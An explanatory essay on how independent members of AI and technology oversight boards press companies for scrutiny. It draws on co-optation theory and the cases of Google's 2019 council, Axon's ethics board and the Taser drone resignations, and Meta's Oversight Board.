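# How independent members of official AI safety boards and review committees press for scrutiny

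## Official oversight bodies and the risk of co-optation

An official AI oversight body is a board, committee or panel that a company or government creates to review its own or others' AI systems. Most include independent members, who do not work for the organisation under review and are expected to judge it freely, even if it pays them. Academics, a former diplomat and the head of a think tank have all accepted such roles. Members can inspect systems and policies that the public cannot, and may have a chance to change them. Critics argue that the arrangement amounts to what sociologists call co-optation: an organisation absorbs its critics, gains legitimacy from their presence, and gives up little or no influence in return.

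A member's influence depends heavily on the body's mandate, which is the written statement of what it may examine and decide, and on what happens to its conclusions. Recipients may ignore the advice of a body with advisory power, while a body with binding power makes decisions that the organisation has agreed to obey, such as holding back a release. Some organisations accept an intermediate arrangement called a duty to respond, under which they must answer advice, usually in public and with reasons, but may still reject it.

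### The kinds of body

The company advisory board is the simplest arrangement. Executives invite outsiders, who meet a few times a year and give their opinions. The police-equipment maker Axon had a board like this, and OpenAI set one up in 2025 to advise on its users' well-being. A committee of a company's own directors has more direct control over decisions, because directors can give orders to management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can delay a release. Meta's Oversight Board also makes binding decisions, about content on Facebook and Instagram, but it operates outside the company in a separate legal entity.

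Governments, unlike companies, can create oversight bodies by law. Legislation establishes a statutory committee and sets its mandate, so the officials it advises cannot simply close it, although they can leave its seats empty. The US Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee this way through a 2020 act. Expert panels, such as those of the European Union and the United Nations, bring scientists together to assess the evidence about AI in general and about particular risks. A company can also invite an outside reviewer, an organisation with no seat on any board or committee, to examine its safety claims, as Anthropic has done with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

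### Five design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) breaks the design of a company board into five choices: responsibilities, legal form, membership, decision rules and resources. The paper counts committees made up entirely of employees as ethics boards, so some of its examples have no independent members.

A board might advise the directors, oversee the release of models and research, help assess risks, check the company's risk management, interpret its ethics principles, or act as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues regard release as one of the most important points to intervene, because the company can still fix or withhold the system. They also warn that a board could do harm, since staff who assume it will catch problems may look less carefully themselves, while a part-time board may manage only a quick sanity check.

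A board's legal form involves a trade-off between independence and knowledge. An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract with the company. It can make decisions that bind the company and is further from the company's internal incentives, but it depends on public information and whatever the company chooses to share. An internal board has access to more information, but senior management can disband it. If the company defies an external board's binding decision, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. In practice, a board may rely more on the threat of publicity, resignations, or a revolt by employees or shareholders.

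The paper's advice on membership is mostly about limiting the company's influence over the board. A board that appoints its own later members is harder to steer over time, and companies should not be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions. Decision rules that look like formalities can matter just as much. A high quorum makes a board more likely to do nothing, and a board that can meet only when the company calls it cannot respond to an emergency. Direct funding gives the company leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer Meta's arrangement of paying money into a trust several years ahead.

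All of this is reasoning about incentives, illustrated with a handful of boards. Schuett and colleagues think boards whose decisions are binding are probably more effective, but they did not measure whether one design reduced risk more than another. Their warning that a bad first round of appointments can make a board fail is better supported, because they had an example.

### Google's council of 2019

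On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, including a privacy economist, a philosopher and a former US deputy secretary of state. The council would meet four times that year, starting in April, with face recognition and fairness in machine learning on the agenda. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Walker, the executive who made the announcement, did not mention any power for the council to stop a project or any duty for Google to respond to it.

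One of the eight was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy economist, resigned by tweet on 30 March. He did not think the council was the right place for the work, according to *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* in Becker's Hospital Review. On 1 April Google employees circulated a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigration. Nearly 2,500 employees signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google closed it, saying it could not function as intended "in the current environment".

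Google's ATEAC council ended before it had reviewed anything. Bryson, who was a member, wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that the first meeting was still a few weeks away, and that members had expected to spend an entire day looking for weaknesses in Google's draft policy on face recognition. By her account, Google wanted people who would be blunt and critical but would also listen, and the staff she had spoken to seemed deeply worried about what the technology could do. This is some evidence that people inside Google wanted the council for more than appearances, but nobody can know what Google would have done with its criticism.

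Several of the dozen experts MIT Technology Review consulted doubted that the council's design could have worked, whoever its members were. Sam Gregory of the human-rights group Witness wanted a body with the authority to reject projects. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, thought four meetings a year were too few to change the course of research or product development. Google acted largely because of pressure from people outside the council, who had asked it to remove one member, but it abolished the council instead.

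### What a member can do

If the council had met, its members could have pressed for scrutiny in much the same ways as the members of any other oversight body, and most of those ways require no formal power.

- Asking for information: a member requests in writing the results of every safety test on a product, including the tests that it failed.
- Recording dissent: a member who loses a vote has the objection and the reasons for it entered in the minutes, so that nobody can later call the decision unanimous.
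- Publishing: members put their findings where outsiders can read them, as Axon's board did in two annual reports.
- Widening the mandate: members who have a face recognition policy to review propose to examine the contracts under which the company sells the system as well.
- Delaying a decision: members refuse to vote on a release until an outside team has tried to break the system's safeguards.
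- Alerting a regulator or the press: a member discovers that the company has kept reports of injuries from a safety regulator, and sends them to the regulator.
- Resigning: Acquisti left Google's council four days after its announcement and told the public.

The list runs roughly from quiet to loud, and members tend to lose more of the company's goodwill when they use the louder means. Dissent and publication largely depend on seemingly harmless requests for documents, because a member who does not know what happened has nothing to dissent from or publish. Companies can frustrate such requests without refusing them. Schuett and colleagues mention late answers, selective emphasis, and important facts hidden in long documents. They suggest comparing sources, since management's reports may be too optimistic and whistleblowers' reports too pessimistic.

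Candidates have more to bargain with before they accept a seat than after, because the organisation still wants their name. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity group Project Include, told MIT Technology Review that people should examine a group before joining it, and that simply asking can change who is in it. Asking can presumably also change the group's mandate, its access to documents and its right to publish.

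### Why members might stay quiet

Members may have all of these means without using any of them. The best-known explanations for this come from studies of dams, city planning, a war and Chinese villages, and they lead to different expectations about what a board member will do.

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave co-optation its modern meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency that built dams and ran farm programmes. He defined it as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to the organisation's stability or survival. In formal co-optation, the organisation does this openly because it needs legitimacy or an orderly way of reaching the public, and the newcomers share responsibility for decisions but not the power to make them. In informal co-optation, the organisation quietly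 gives real influence to a group strong enough to hurt it. Selznick found that the agency had formally co-opted local farmers' associations and informally co-opted the agricultural colleges and the Farm Bureau, a powerful farmers' lobby. The colleges and the Farm Bureau steered the agency's land and farm policies towards their own interests.

Selznick's account of co-optation suggests that eminent members of an AI board who have no group backing them will take some of the blame and change little. A member who can bring the support of a regulator, a large customer or the company's own staff may win concessions, probably in private. In Selznick's cases of informal co-optation, the organisation changed, although "co-opted" has since come to mean "neutralised".

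Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in US federal housing policy, ranked forms of participation by how much power they give participants. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) has eight rungs: manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Most company advisory boards would stand at consultation or placation. At placation, officials choose a few people for a board and let them advise, but keep the right to judge whether the advice is legitimate or feasible. Members can attend and speak, and are treated courteously, but they cannot make officials act on their advice. A board moves up the ladder by gaining votes, vetoes and money. Arnstein conceded that the ladder was a simplification. It also measures formal power, so it may underrate a weak body that publishes its findings. And Arnstein was writing about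 poor residents whose neighbourhoods officials were rebuilding, a group that a panel of professors does not obviously represent.

Even people with formal power sometimes keep quiet. James Thomson was an aide to senior State Department officials from 1961 to 1964 and then spent two years on the National Security Council staff (Overseas Press Club of America). In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) asked why officials with private doubts had not opposed the war harder. Part of his answer was the "effectiveness trap". An official's standing depends on a reputation for being effective, and objecting too often damages it, so doubters give way on one question to be heard on the next, where the same reasoning leads them to give way again. It also discourages them from resigning, which would use up all their influence at once. Thomson also noticed that the government could make a doubter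 comfortable by treating him as the resident devil's advocate, which let him feel he had done his duty and let his colleagues feel they had heard the other side.

A co-opted board member would raise small, practical objections and save the large one for a better occasion. This is hard to detect from outside because sensible patience looks the same for the first year or two. One rough test is whether the member can say in advance which decision would make them stop waiting and raise the large objection.

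The economist Albert Hirschman cited Thomson's essay in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation that is getting worse, and voice means staying and trying to change it. Loyalty delays exit and so gives voice time to work. Hirschman argued that voice is usually stronger when the listener believes the speaker might leave. The tame dissenter has little influence because everyone knows what he will say and that he will stay. But exit can also weaken voice. If the members who care most leave first, those who remain are the least likely to complain. Hirschman also noted that when an organisation's mistakes harm everybody, as a government's may in a war, leaving doesn't protect the person who leaves. He allowed that it could then be useful to have some enlightened people still inside when a crisis arrives, even rather spineless ones, though he knew that opportunists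 would readily use this argument.

In *Rightful Resistance in Rural China* (2006), the political scientists Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li studied villagers who protested within the rules, quoting the central government's own laws and policies against local officials who charged illegal fees or rigged village elections. The villagers professed loyalty to the system and demanded only that officials follow its rules. This worked best when someone higher up had their own reasons to want the local officials to comply. A member of an AI board can do the same by pointing to a commitment in the board's mandate or the company's published safety policy that management has not honoured, and looking for an ally among the directors, regulators or staff.

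Quoting a company's own rules to it works only if the rules are precise enough to break. Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, said in 2019 that Google could interpret its AI principles in ways that never compromised its growth strategy. Quoting principles like those doesn't help a board member. A promise to publish a report by a certain date is much more useful, though the company can always rewrite a rule once people start to use it.

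### Leaving or staying

Insiders sometimes get results, and some people argue that they should keep trying. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff who object, journalists who investigate and critics who explain the issues have achieved a remarkable amount for the little effort that has gone into it. He thinks this is because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the villains. One of his examples is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. The bill would have made it very hard for the US government to halt a dangerous training run, and would have overridden several state laws. After fierce criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state law. Wiblin says the concession was partial, because it still seemed to leave the states unable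 to stop a model from being trained. Much of the criticism also came from outside the company, so the episode is better evidence for pressure in general than for the value of a seat on an oversight board.

The opposite advice gained ground in the autumn of 2026. On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that important staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged, and that calls for a slowdown from the companies' chief executives increased it further. The surge therefore cannot be credited to one resignation alone, and it does not show that any decision changed.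 Two days after Coxon resigned, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explained its author's move to METR, made in order to press for change from outside the company.

On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asked others to follow. He addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He grants that there are "real reasons to continue" at the companies, above all better information and resources, but argues that safety work there is not slowing the race enough because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He also distrusts the reasons people give themselves for staying, because for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue research he loved. He quotes Coxon on colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable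 and concentrated on making their own part of it as safe as they could. Their situation is close to Thomson's trap, except that it involves fatalism rather than ambition.

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 31 October 2026) argues against the general position, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which includes the claim that safety-minded employees should quit whatever their role. Its author, the blogger Scott Alexander, also wants a global pause. But he argues that it may never come, and that the outcome would then depend on whether the leading companies care about safety and have good people working on it. He says resignations now would sacrifice that fallback for at most a tiny improvement in the chance of a pause. This is Hirschman's worry about the most committed members leaving first, with much higher stakes.

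In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that quitting while raising the alarm clearly works. He conceded that a pause probably will not happen and that much of the hope lies in handling its absence well. The two differ mainly over the effect of one more departure, which Alexander expects to weaken a safety team and Mowshowitz expects to help bring about a pause and perhaps improve the outcome without one. Coxon's case supports Mowshowitz on publicity, but it does not show what happens to the teams that people leave, which may take years to become clear.

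Employees can avoid the choice by speaking collectively. In 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the letter asked for preparation, not a slowdown, so people could sign without agreeing that the time to slow down had come. This must also have made it easier for the companies to endorse. Alexander later proposed, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, that employees form organisations that could investigate broken promises or threaten a strike. He argues that if a dozen top researchers threaten to walk out, the company will want to negotiate because they are so hard to replace. Speaking alone is riskier. OpenAI fired three safety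 researchers in October 2026 over what it called a breach of trust, and Wiblin complains that it would not say exactly what the breach was.

Everyone in this dispute is talking about employees, and the arguments change when the person deciding is an outside board member. Bengio's best reason for staying, access to information, is weaker for someone who sees what the company has prepared for a quarterly meeting. Alexander's fear of emptying the safety teams hardly applies. An outsider with a university post also has less money at stake and can more easily be a nuisance, although Thomson's trap works through the wish to keep influence, which has little to do with salary. But the outsider's threat to leave is also weaker, because the company loses a name rather than scarce skill, and it can find another name or, as Google did, do without the board. Members can strengthen the threat by leaving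 together, as nine of the eleven members of Axon's board did in 2022.

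## Axon's AI Ethics Board

Axon Enterprise, an Arizona company, makes the Taser, a stun weapon that fires electrified darts. About 94% of US police agencies issue Tasers, and Axon is also the country's largest producer of police body cameras, according to *Axon’s Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report by former members of the company's ethics board. Axon set up the board in 2018 to advise it on policing products that use AI. Over four years, the board helped keep face recognition off Axon's cameras. It ended after nine members resigned together over a plan to put Taser-armed drones in schools.

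### Pay, access and promises

Axon was considering face recognition for its body cameras when it launched the board, as Segarra reported in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* (2018). The board could advise on products but not approve or block them. On 26 April 2018, the day of its first meeting, more than 40 civil rights, technology and other groups wrote to it. They called real-time face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical, and argued that an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed neighbourhoods. Axon had invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join, but most declined, some of them put off by the non-disclosure agreements members had to sign.

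By June 2019 the board had eleven members, with backgrounds in AI, privacy, policing and civil liberties among other fields. Axon picked the first members, who then suggested and approved new ones along with later members. Axon directly paid both the members who were judging it and their staff, though the sums were modest. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) disclosed that each member could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, and that Axon covered travel. Some members turned down the meeting fee or gave it to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that staffed the board and largely set its agenda. The centre's director, the law professor Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

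Axon made written commitments to the board, called operating principles. It promised to let the board discuss any new AI application or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, to consult the board before launching a product that raised ethical concerns, and to provide details of its algorithms and training data. In 2019 the members reported that Axon had kept to the principles and had answered every request for information. Axon's presentations took up so much of the early meetings that members had little time to deliberate, until they asked for briefings in advance.

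The non-disclosure agreements covered products still in development. Members could discuss and criticise a product once Axon made it public, but had to keep the details confidential if the company dropped it. Some of the board's possible successes are therefore impossible to check, because members could not tell anyone about a bad idea they had persuaded Axon to abandon.

### Keeping face recognition off the cameras

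Face recognition took up more of the board's first year than any other technology. Members sent Axon's engineers detailed questions and examined three possible uses: identifying a driver who has forgotten a licence, finding missing people whose families have registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. They had picked these as potentially less controversial, but each turned out to be more complicated than it looked. Police could ask a driver to consent to a scan, for example, but people often do not feel free to refuse an officer. A list built from open warrants would consist mostly of people wanted for minor offences.

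The board published its conclusions on 27 June 2019. It found face recognition too unreliable for body cameras, and less accurate for women, young people and people of colour. It asked Axon not to proceed with face-matching products, either on cameras or in the online service where police store evidence. The board would reconsider cameras only if the technology became far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups. It also wanted evidence of real benefits before Axon developed the technology, and an open democratic process before any jurisdiction adopted it.

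Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, responded the same day in a statement quoted by Complex, saying the company would not commercialise face matching on its body cameras "at this time". The statement was narrower than the request because it did not cover research or the evidence service. The Policing Project's release, *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019), described it more broadly, as an agreement to keep face recognition off Axon's products.

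The board deserves much of the credit for Axon's public promise, but less for the absence of a face-matching product. Axon probably gave up little by making the promise. It had told the board that nobody at the company was working on putting face matching into a product, and camera batteries could not have supported continuous scanning through an officer's shift. Smith cited technical limits as well as ethical concerns. The civil rights groups had also asked for a ban, in stronger terms, before the board first met.

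The board published two more reports. One, in October 2019, called for industry-wide regulation of licence plate readers after Axon said it would enter that market. The other reviewed the board's work in 2020. In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), the nine who left also credited the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. They said Axon created a coalition of community leaders to advise on products because they had insisted that its real customers were communities, not the police. They added that Axon had sometimes rejected their advice.

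### A year spent on the Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. Members decided, with the company's agreement, to consider only a pilot for situations where approaching someone would endanger an officer. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could carry the Taser closer and perhaps save that person's life.

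The board worked on the proposal for more than a year, mostly through a subcommittee that did research and consulted Axon's staff. It drew up strict safeguards to give the pilot the best chance of success. A supervisor would have to confirm that each use was permitted before the weapon could fire, local legislators would have to authorise the programme, and the public would be able to see video of each incident. Some members wanted to know whether Tasers lead police to use more force overall, and Axon agreed to pay for a literature review. The reviewer found only three studies that addressed cause and effect, with mixed results. In Chicago, total use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers and gun use did not fall, although incidents decreased after Axon changed its training materials.

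In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot, even assuming Axon would adopt every safeguard. The minority thought the chance to reduce police shootings, which kill more than a thousand people a year in the United States, justified a trial in a few cities. The majority agreed that the potential benefit was serious but did not trust the safeguards to hold. If the pilot succeeded, Axon could sell the drone to many of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies, including some with weak oversight. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, and they were preparing a report on their reasons, which the company had agreed they could publish.

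### From the announcement to the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon (2022) announced that it had begun developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. It expected a working prototype in 2023 and a full system in 2024. Axon acknowledged in the announcement that most of the board had advised against the police version, and asked the board to look at the question again.

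The board had briefly discussed drones in schools but had never evaluated them. The new plan also relied on networks of live cameras, a form of surveillance that members had warned Axon against for years. Members learned of the plan only that week. Friedman told the Associated Press that they had "begged the company not to do it", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. After the announcement, the whole board, including members who had supported the pilot, called the decision "deeply regrettable" in a statement that Axon tweeted. In the extracts in DroneDJ's *Axon begins Taser drone development amid backlash from ethics advisory board* (2022), members said they still disagreed about police drones but were all concerned about how Axon had handled the school plan.

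Smith told the Associated Press that he went public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" in the police at Uvalde, who waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. He feared that if he held back for six months, people would forget the pain and concentrate on what could go wrong. On Reddit he said he wanted to hear from a much wider range of people. He denied ignoring the board and said its open dissent showed that it was "not a whitewash". Friedman replied that Axon was a couple of years from having anything to sell, so no emergency justified skipping the board. Smith never really answered this, and the risks he feared people would concentrate on were what the board existed to examine.

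Smith had some room to argue about the wording of the operating principles. Axon had promised to consult before "launching a product", and he stressed that it had launched nothing. But the company had also promised a discussion when it was only considering a risky technology. Friedman and colleagues regarded the announcement as a breach of Axon's promise to consult.

Reports differ on what happened next. The Associated Press said that Axon halted the project on Monday 6 June, after most of the board had resigned. *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022), a Reuters account published by Al Arabiya English, is more exact about the order. On Sunday 5 June, board member Wael Abd-Almageed, a computer engineer, told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Later that day Smith announced the pause and regretted that some members had "chosen to withdraw". The nine published their joint resignation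 the next day. The pause therefore came before the formal resignations but after Axon knew about them.

Reports also differ on the size of the board. The Policing Project's press release, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), and Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) both give 13 members. Reuters and the former members' report give 12, which fits the 8 to 4 vote. The figure of 11 dates from 2019. The best evidence is that nine of the 12 members resigned, and the board disbanded soon afterwards.

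### What the resignations achieved

In Hirschman's terms, the members tried voice first and exit second. They had voted against the narrower plan, pleaded in private and unanimously criticised the company in public, but Smith was still defending the project on Reddit on 3 June. He paused it two days later, on the day he learned that nine members were resigning. The timing suggests that the resignations prompted the pause, but public criticism was also growing, and Smith attributed his decision to "feedback" in general. The press had covered the board's dissent before anyone resigned, and it later covered a unanimous warning from OpenAI's well-being council, though no one had resigned from that council.

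The pause was also an easy concession. Smith described the school drone as "an idea, not a product", and said it was a long way off. By January 2023, according to Friedman and colleagues, he was trying to win over teachers, policymakers and the public. That April Axon said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" payloads, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, as The Markup reported in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. Sky-Hero had already equipped some of its machines with a distraction device as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. A spokesperson told The Markup in September 2023 that the Taser drone was still at an early stage and not for sale.

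Axon's drone business has since grown much larger. It now owns Dedrone, a system that detects and counters other people's drones, and Axon (2026) announced in October that the Department of Homeland Security had chosen the system to protect critical infrastructure. The following month, Axon's *Connected for Safety* (2026) listed drones and robotics among the company's products but did not mention a drone armed with a Taser. Axon originally aimed to finish the Taser drone in 2024. The resignations may have contributed to the delay, but so may technical difficulty or a lack of buyers.

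After leaving, the members could no longer see what Axon was planning. They had valued that access because it let them warn the public and lawmakers. In January 2023 they published their report on the drone, with the arguments on both sides of the vote and the full list of safeguards. Their non-disclosure agreements allowed this because Axon had already made the project public. An investor, the Jubitz Family Foundation, asked shareholders to vote to stop the drones and complained that the company had not sought meaningful input from its board. Axon replied that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but did not share its analysis with The Markup.

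### The council that replaced the board

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, to advise on "a limited number of products per year". An Axon executive vice-president led it. A year later, The Markup found no public reports or operating principles from the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. Axon would not make council members available for interview or say directly whether the council was advising on armed drones.

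Axon still calls the council independent. Its members may well speak frankly in private, but outsiders had much less information about the council in 2023 than about the first board in 2019, when that board published its fees, the promises Axon had made to it and its complaints about meetings. The resignations removed the people most willing to object, and Axon then chose a structure that gave it more control.

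### Face recognition returns

On 2 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of Axon body cameras with face recognition, involving up to 50 officers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the trial alarming and said the force was the first in the world to use these Axon devices (EFF, 2025). Police1 reported that the cameras were used to look for 6,341 people on a watch list and another 724 with serious warrants. Officers did not learn of matches on the street, because trained staff reviewed them later.

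The trial, which used a list of about 7,000 people, was a version of the third use that Axon's board had considered in 2019. In an Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado, Friedman said he was concerned that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting. He said nobody should use such technologies without a clear indication of their benefits, one of the board's original conditions. Smith defended the trial as early field research, not a product launch. Read literally, his 2019 promise concerned commercial products, so the trial did not break it. In making it, he had not said what would have to change before Axon returned to the technology.

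The trial did face scrutiny from a regulator, Alberta's privacy commissioner. She objected that police had started it before she had finished assessing the privacy risks, and said the law made no exception for pilots. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need her approval. The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, had reviewed the plan in September 2025 without objecting. Ryan Calo, a law professor who had resigned from Axon's ethics board, told The Markup in 2023 that ethics needed law as a backstop, though the law did not prevent the Edmonton trial.

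The Israeli company Corsight AI supplied the matching software, which stopped working for a week because of a fault, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The commission's chair said that police would report on the trial before going further. The privacy commissioner was still reviewing the project in April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). Ottawa's police board approved a plan for Axon cameras that June, but the force specified in its list of risks that they would not use face recognition, Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition* (2026) reported.

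On 24 October 2026, Axon (2026) announced its next camera, the Body 5, with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and 20% more battery life than the previous one. A Pro version can scan a driving licence and check for warrants in seconds. Axon did not mention face recognition in the announcement, but the extra battery life and computing power weaken the practical limits that had made it easy for the company to do without the technology in 2019.

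## Meta's Oversight Board

Axon paid its board members directly and could ignore their advice. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, gave its Oversight Board much firmer protection. The board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, traces the idea to 2018, when the company was under attack over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and hate speech in Myanmar. Members began work in 2020. They mainly judge what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, so the board is not an AI safety body in the narrow sense. But Meta increasingly leaves moderation to automated systems, more of the board's cases now concern AI-generated video, and several members want AI companies to copy the arrangement.

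### Money, decisions and replies

Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust. Trustees separate from Meta decide how to spend the money, according to a note in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Meta also cannot dismiss any of the board's 20 current members for decisions it dislikes, as the board's co-chairs explain in *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues).

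A case usually starts when a user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals turns to the board, though Meta can also refer cases. Members choose which cases to hear, and their orders to restore, remove or label a post are binding. In a recent case, Meta promised in *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) to comply within seven days and to take similar action on identical posts in the same context when that was "technically and operationally possible". The binding power therefore covers one post and its copies, but not the rule under which Meta made its mistake.

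To change the rule, members have to make recommendations. They attach these to their fuller decisions and to policy advisory opinions, which they write when Meta asks for their views on a broad question. Recommendations are only advisory, but Meta must respond to them and sends its first reply within 60 days. It also reports on its progress twice a year.

### What the 75% figure counts

By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Meta had adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part", according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). Yoshino and Lemos are both board members, and the count is the board's own. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025.

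Meta also assesses its own progress on the board's recommendations. It gives each one a level of commitment, such as "implementing in part", and a status, such as "complete", so a recommendation can be marked as both partly implemented and complete. Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025 has 89 entries, 21 of which Meta marked complete. At least four of those 21 had not met the test the board had set for them.

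Two of the four items concern CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow what was spreading on Facebook. Meta has since replaced it with the Content Library. The board wanted Meta to give former CrowdTangle users access to the new service within three weeks of applying. It would consider this done once Meta provided a full list of those users and showed that at least 75% had got access in time. Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy. It described its new application portal and marked the item complete. The board had also asked for a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said they could continue their work with the Content Library. Meta mentioned no survey in its update and closed that item too.

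The board may have scored these items more harshly. It counts implementation "as verified through published information", according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*. But a figure that includes partial adoption reveals little about how much of each proposal Meta adopted, and it gives a better-worded notice the same weight as a change in how Meta treats politicians. The board and Meta also both have a reason to prefer a high number, since the board needs to show influence and Meta needs to show that it listens.

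The most convincing successes are small and specific. Members asked Meta to tell people when it had removed their posts at a government's request, and Meta began doing so. Turner reports that over one year the rate of these notifications rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, and approached 100% for posts restricted under local law. The co-chairs also credit the board with Meta's protocol for wars and other crises, and with a scheme that lets people avoid a penalty for a first minor violation by completing an educational exercise.

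### Cross-check

Members can judge a case only on what Meta tells them, and in 2021 they discovered that it had told them too little about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users an extra review before Meta removed their posts. When the board examined Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump that year, the company said it used cross-check for only a small number of decisions. In September the Wall Street Journal revealed from leaked documents that the programme covered millions of users. In October the board said publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming and that some of its answers had been incomplete.

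Facebook then asked for an advisory opinion on the programme. This gave members a reason to question the company about the whole system, which a case about a single post would not have done. They published the opinion in December 2022, finding that Meta was favouring some high-profile users, whose posts could stay up for days after reviewers first identified them as violations. Aswad and colleagues point out that a post spreads fastest and does most harm in those days. The co-chairs count more than 32 recommendations on cross-check, including that Meta publish more about how the programme works and take violating posts down during the second review. They list these among the board's achievements but do not say how many Meta carried out.

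The board deserves credit for turning an embarrassment into a published inquiry. But it learned of the problem only through a leak and a newspaper, after its members had asked about the programme and received a misleading answer. The duty to respond covers recommendations, so it could not protect members from a misleading answer to a question they asked during a case.

Cross-check came up again in October 2026, when Meta removed accounts belonging to "No Kings", a movement against President Trump's policies, as it was preparing nationwide protests. Meta apologised and blamed an automated system that had misread a spike in the accounts' "reading" activity. The board said the accounts should have been in cross-check, which would probably have prevented the error, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). Members had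 once objected to the programme as a privilege for prominent users, but now wanted it to protect political activists. The board can criticise Meta publicly but cannot fine it, whereas Brazil's electoral court doubled a daily fine on Meta the same week over its handling of political content.

### From one video to the rules on deepfakes

In its work on AI-generated content, the board has deliberately used narrow cases to raise broader issues. In February 2024 it ruled on a clip of President Biden edited to make an innocent gesture look indecent. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only AI-made video of people saying things they had never said. The clip was not made with AI and showed an action rather than speech, so the board let Meta leave it up. But members called the rule incoherent. They urged Meta to extend it to audio and to fake footage of people's actions, and to label more fakes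 instead of removing them. Two months later Meta announced labels for a much wider range of AI-made images, video and audio, with a more prominent label for material likely to deceive the public on an important matter. Meta said it had drawn on the board's advice as well as its own surveys and consultations.

Meta had labels but did not always apply them. By mid-2025 the board was calling the company's failure to enforce its rules consistently "incoherent and unjustifiable", according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*.

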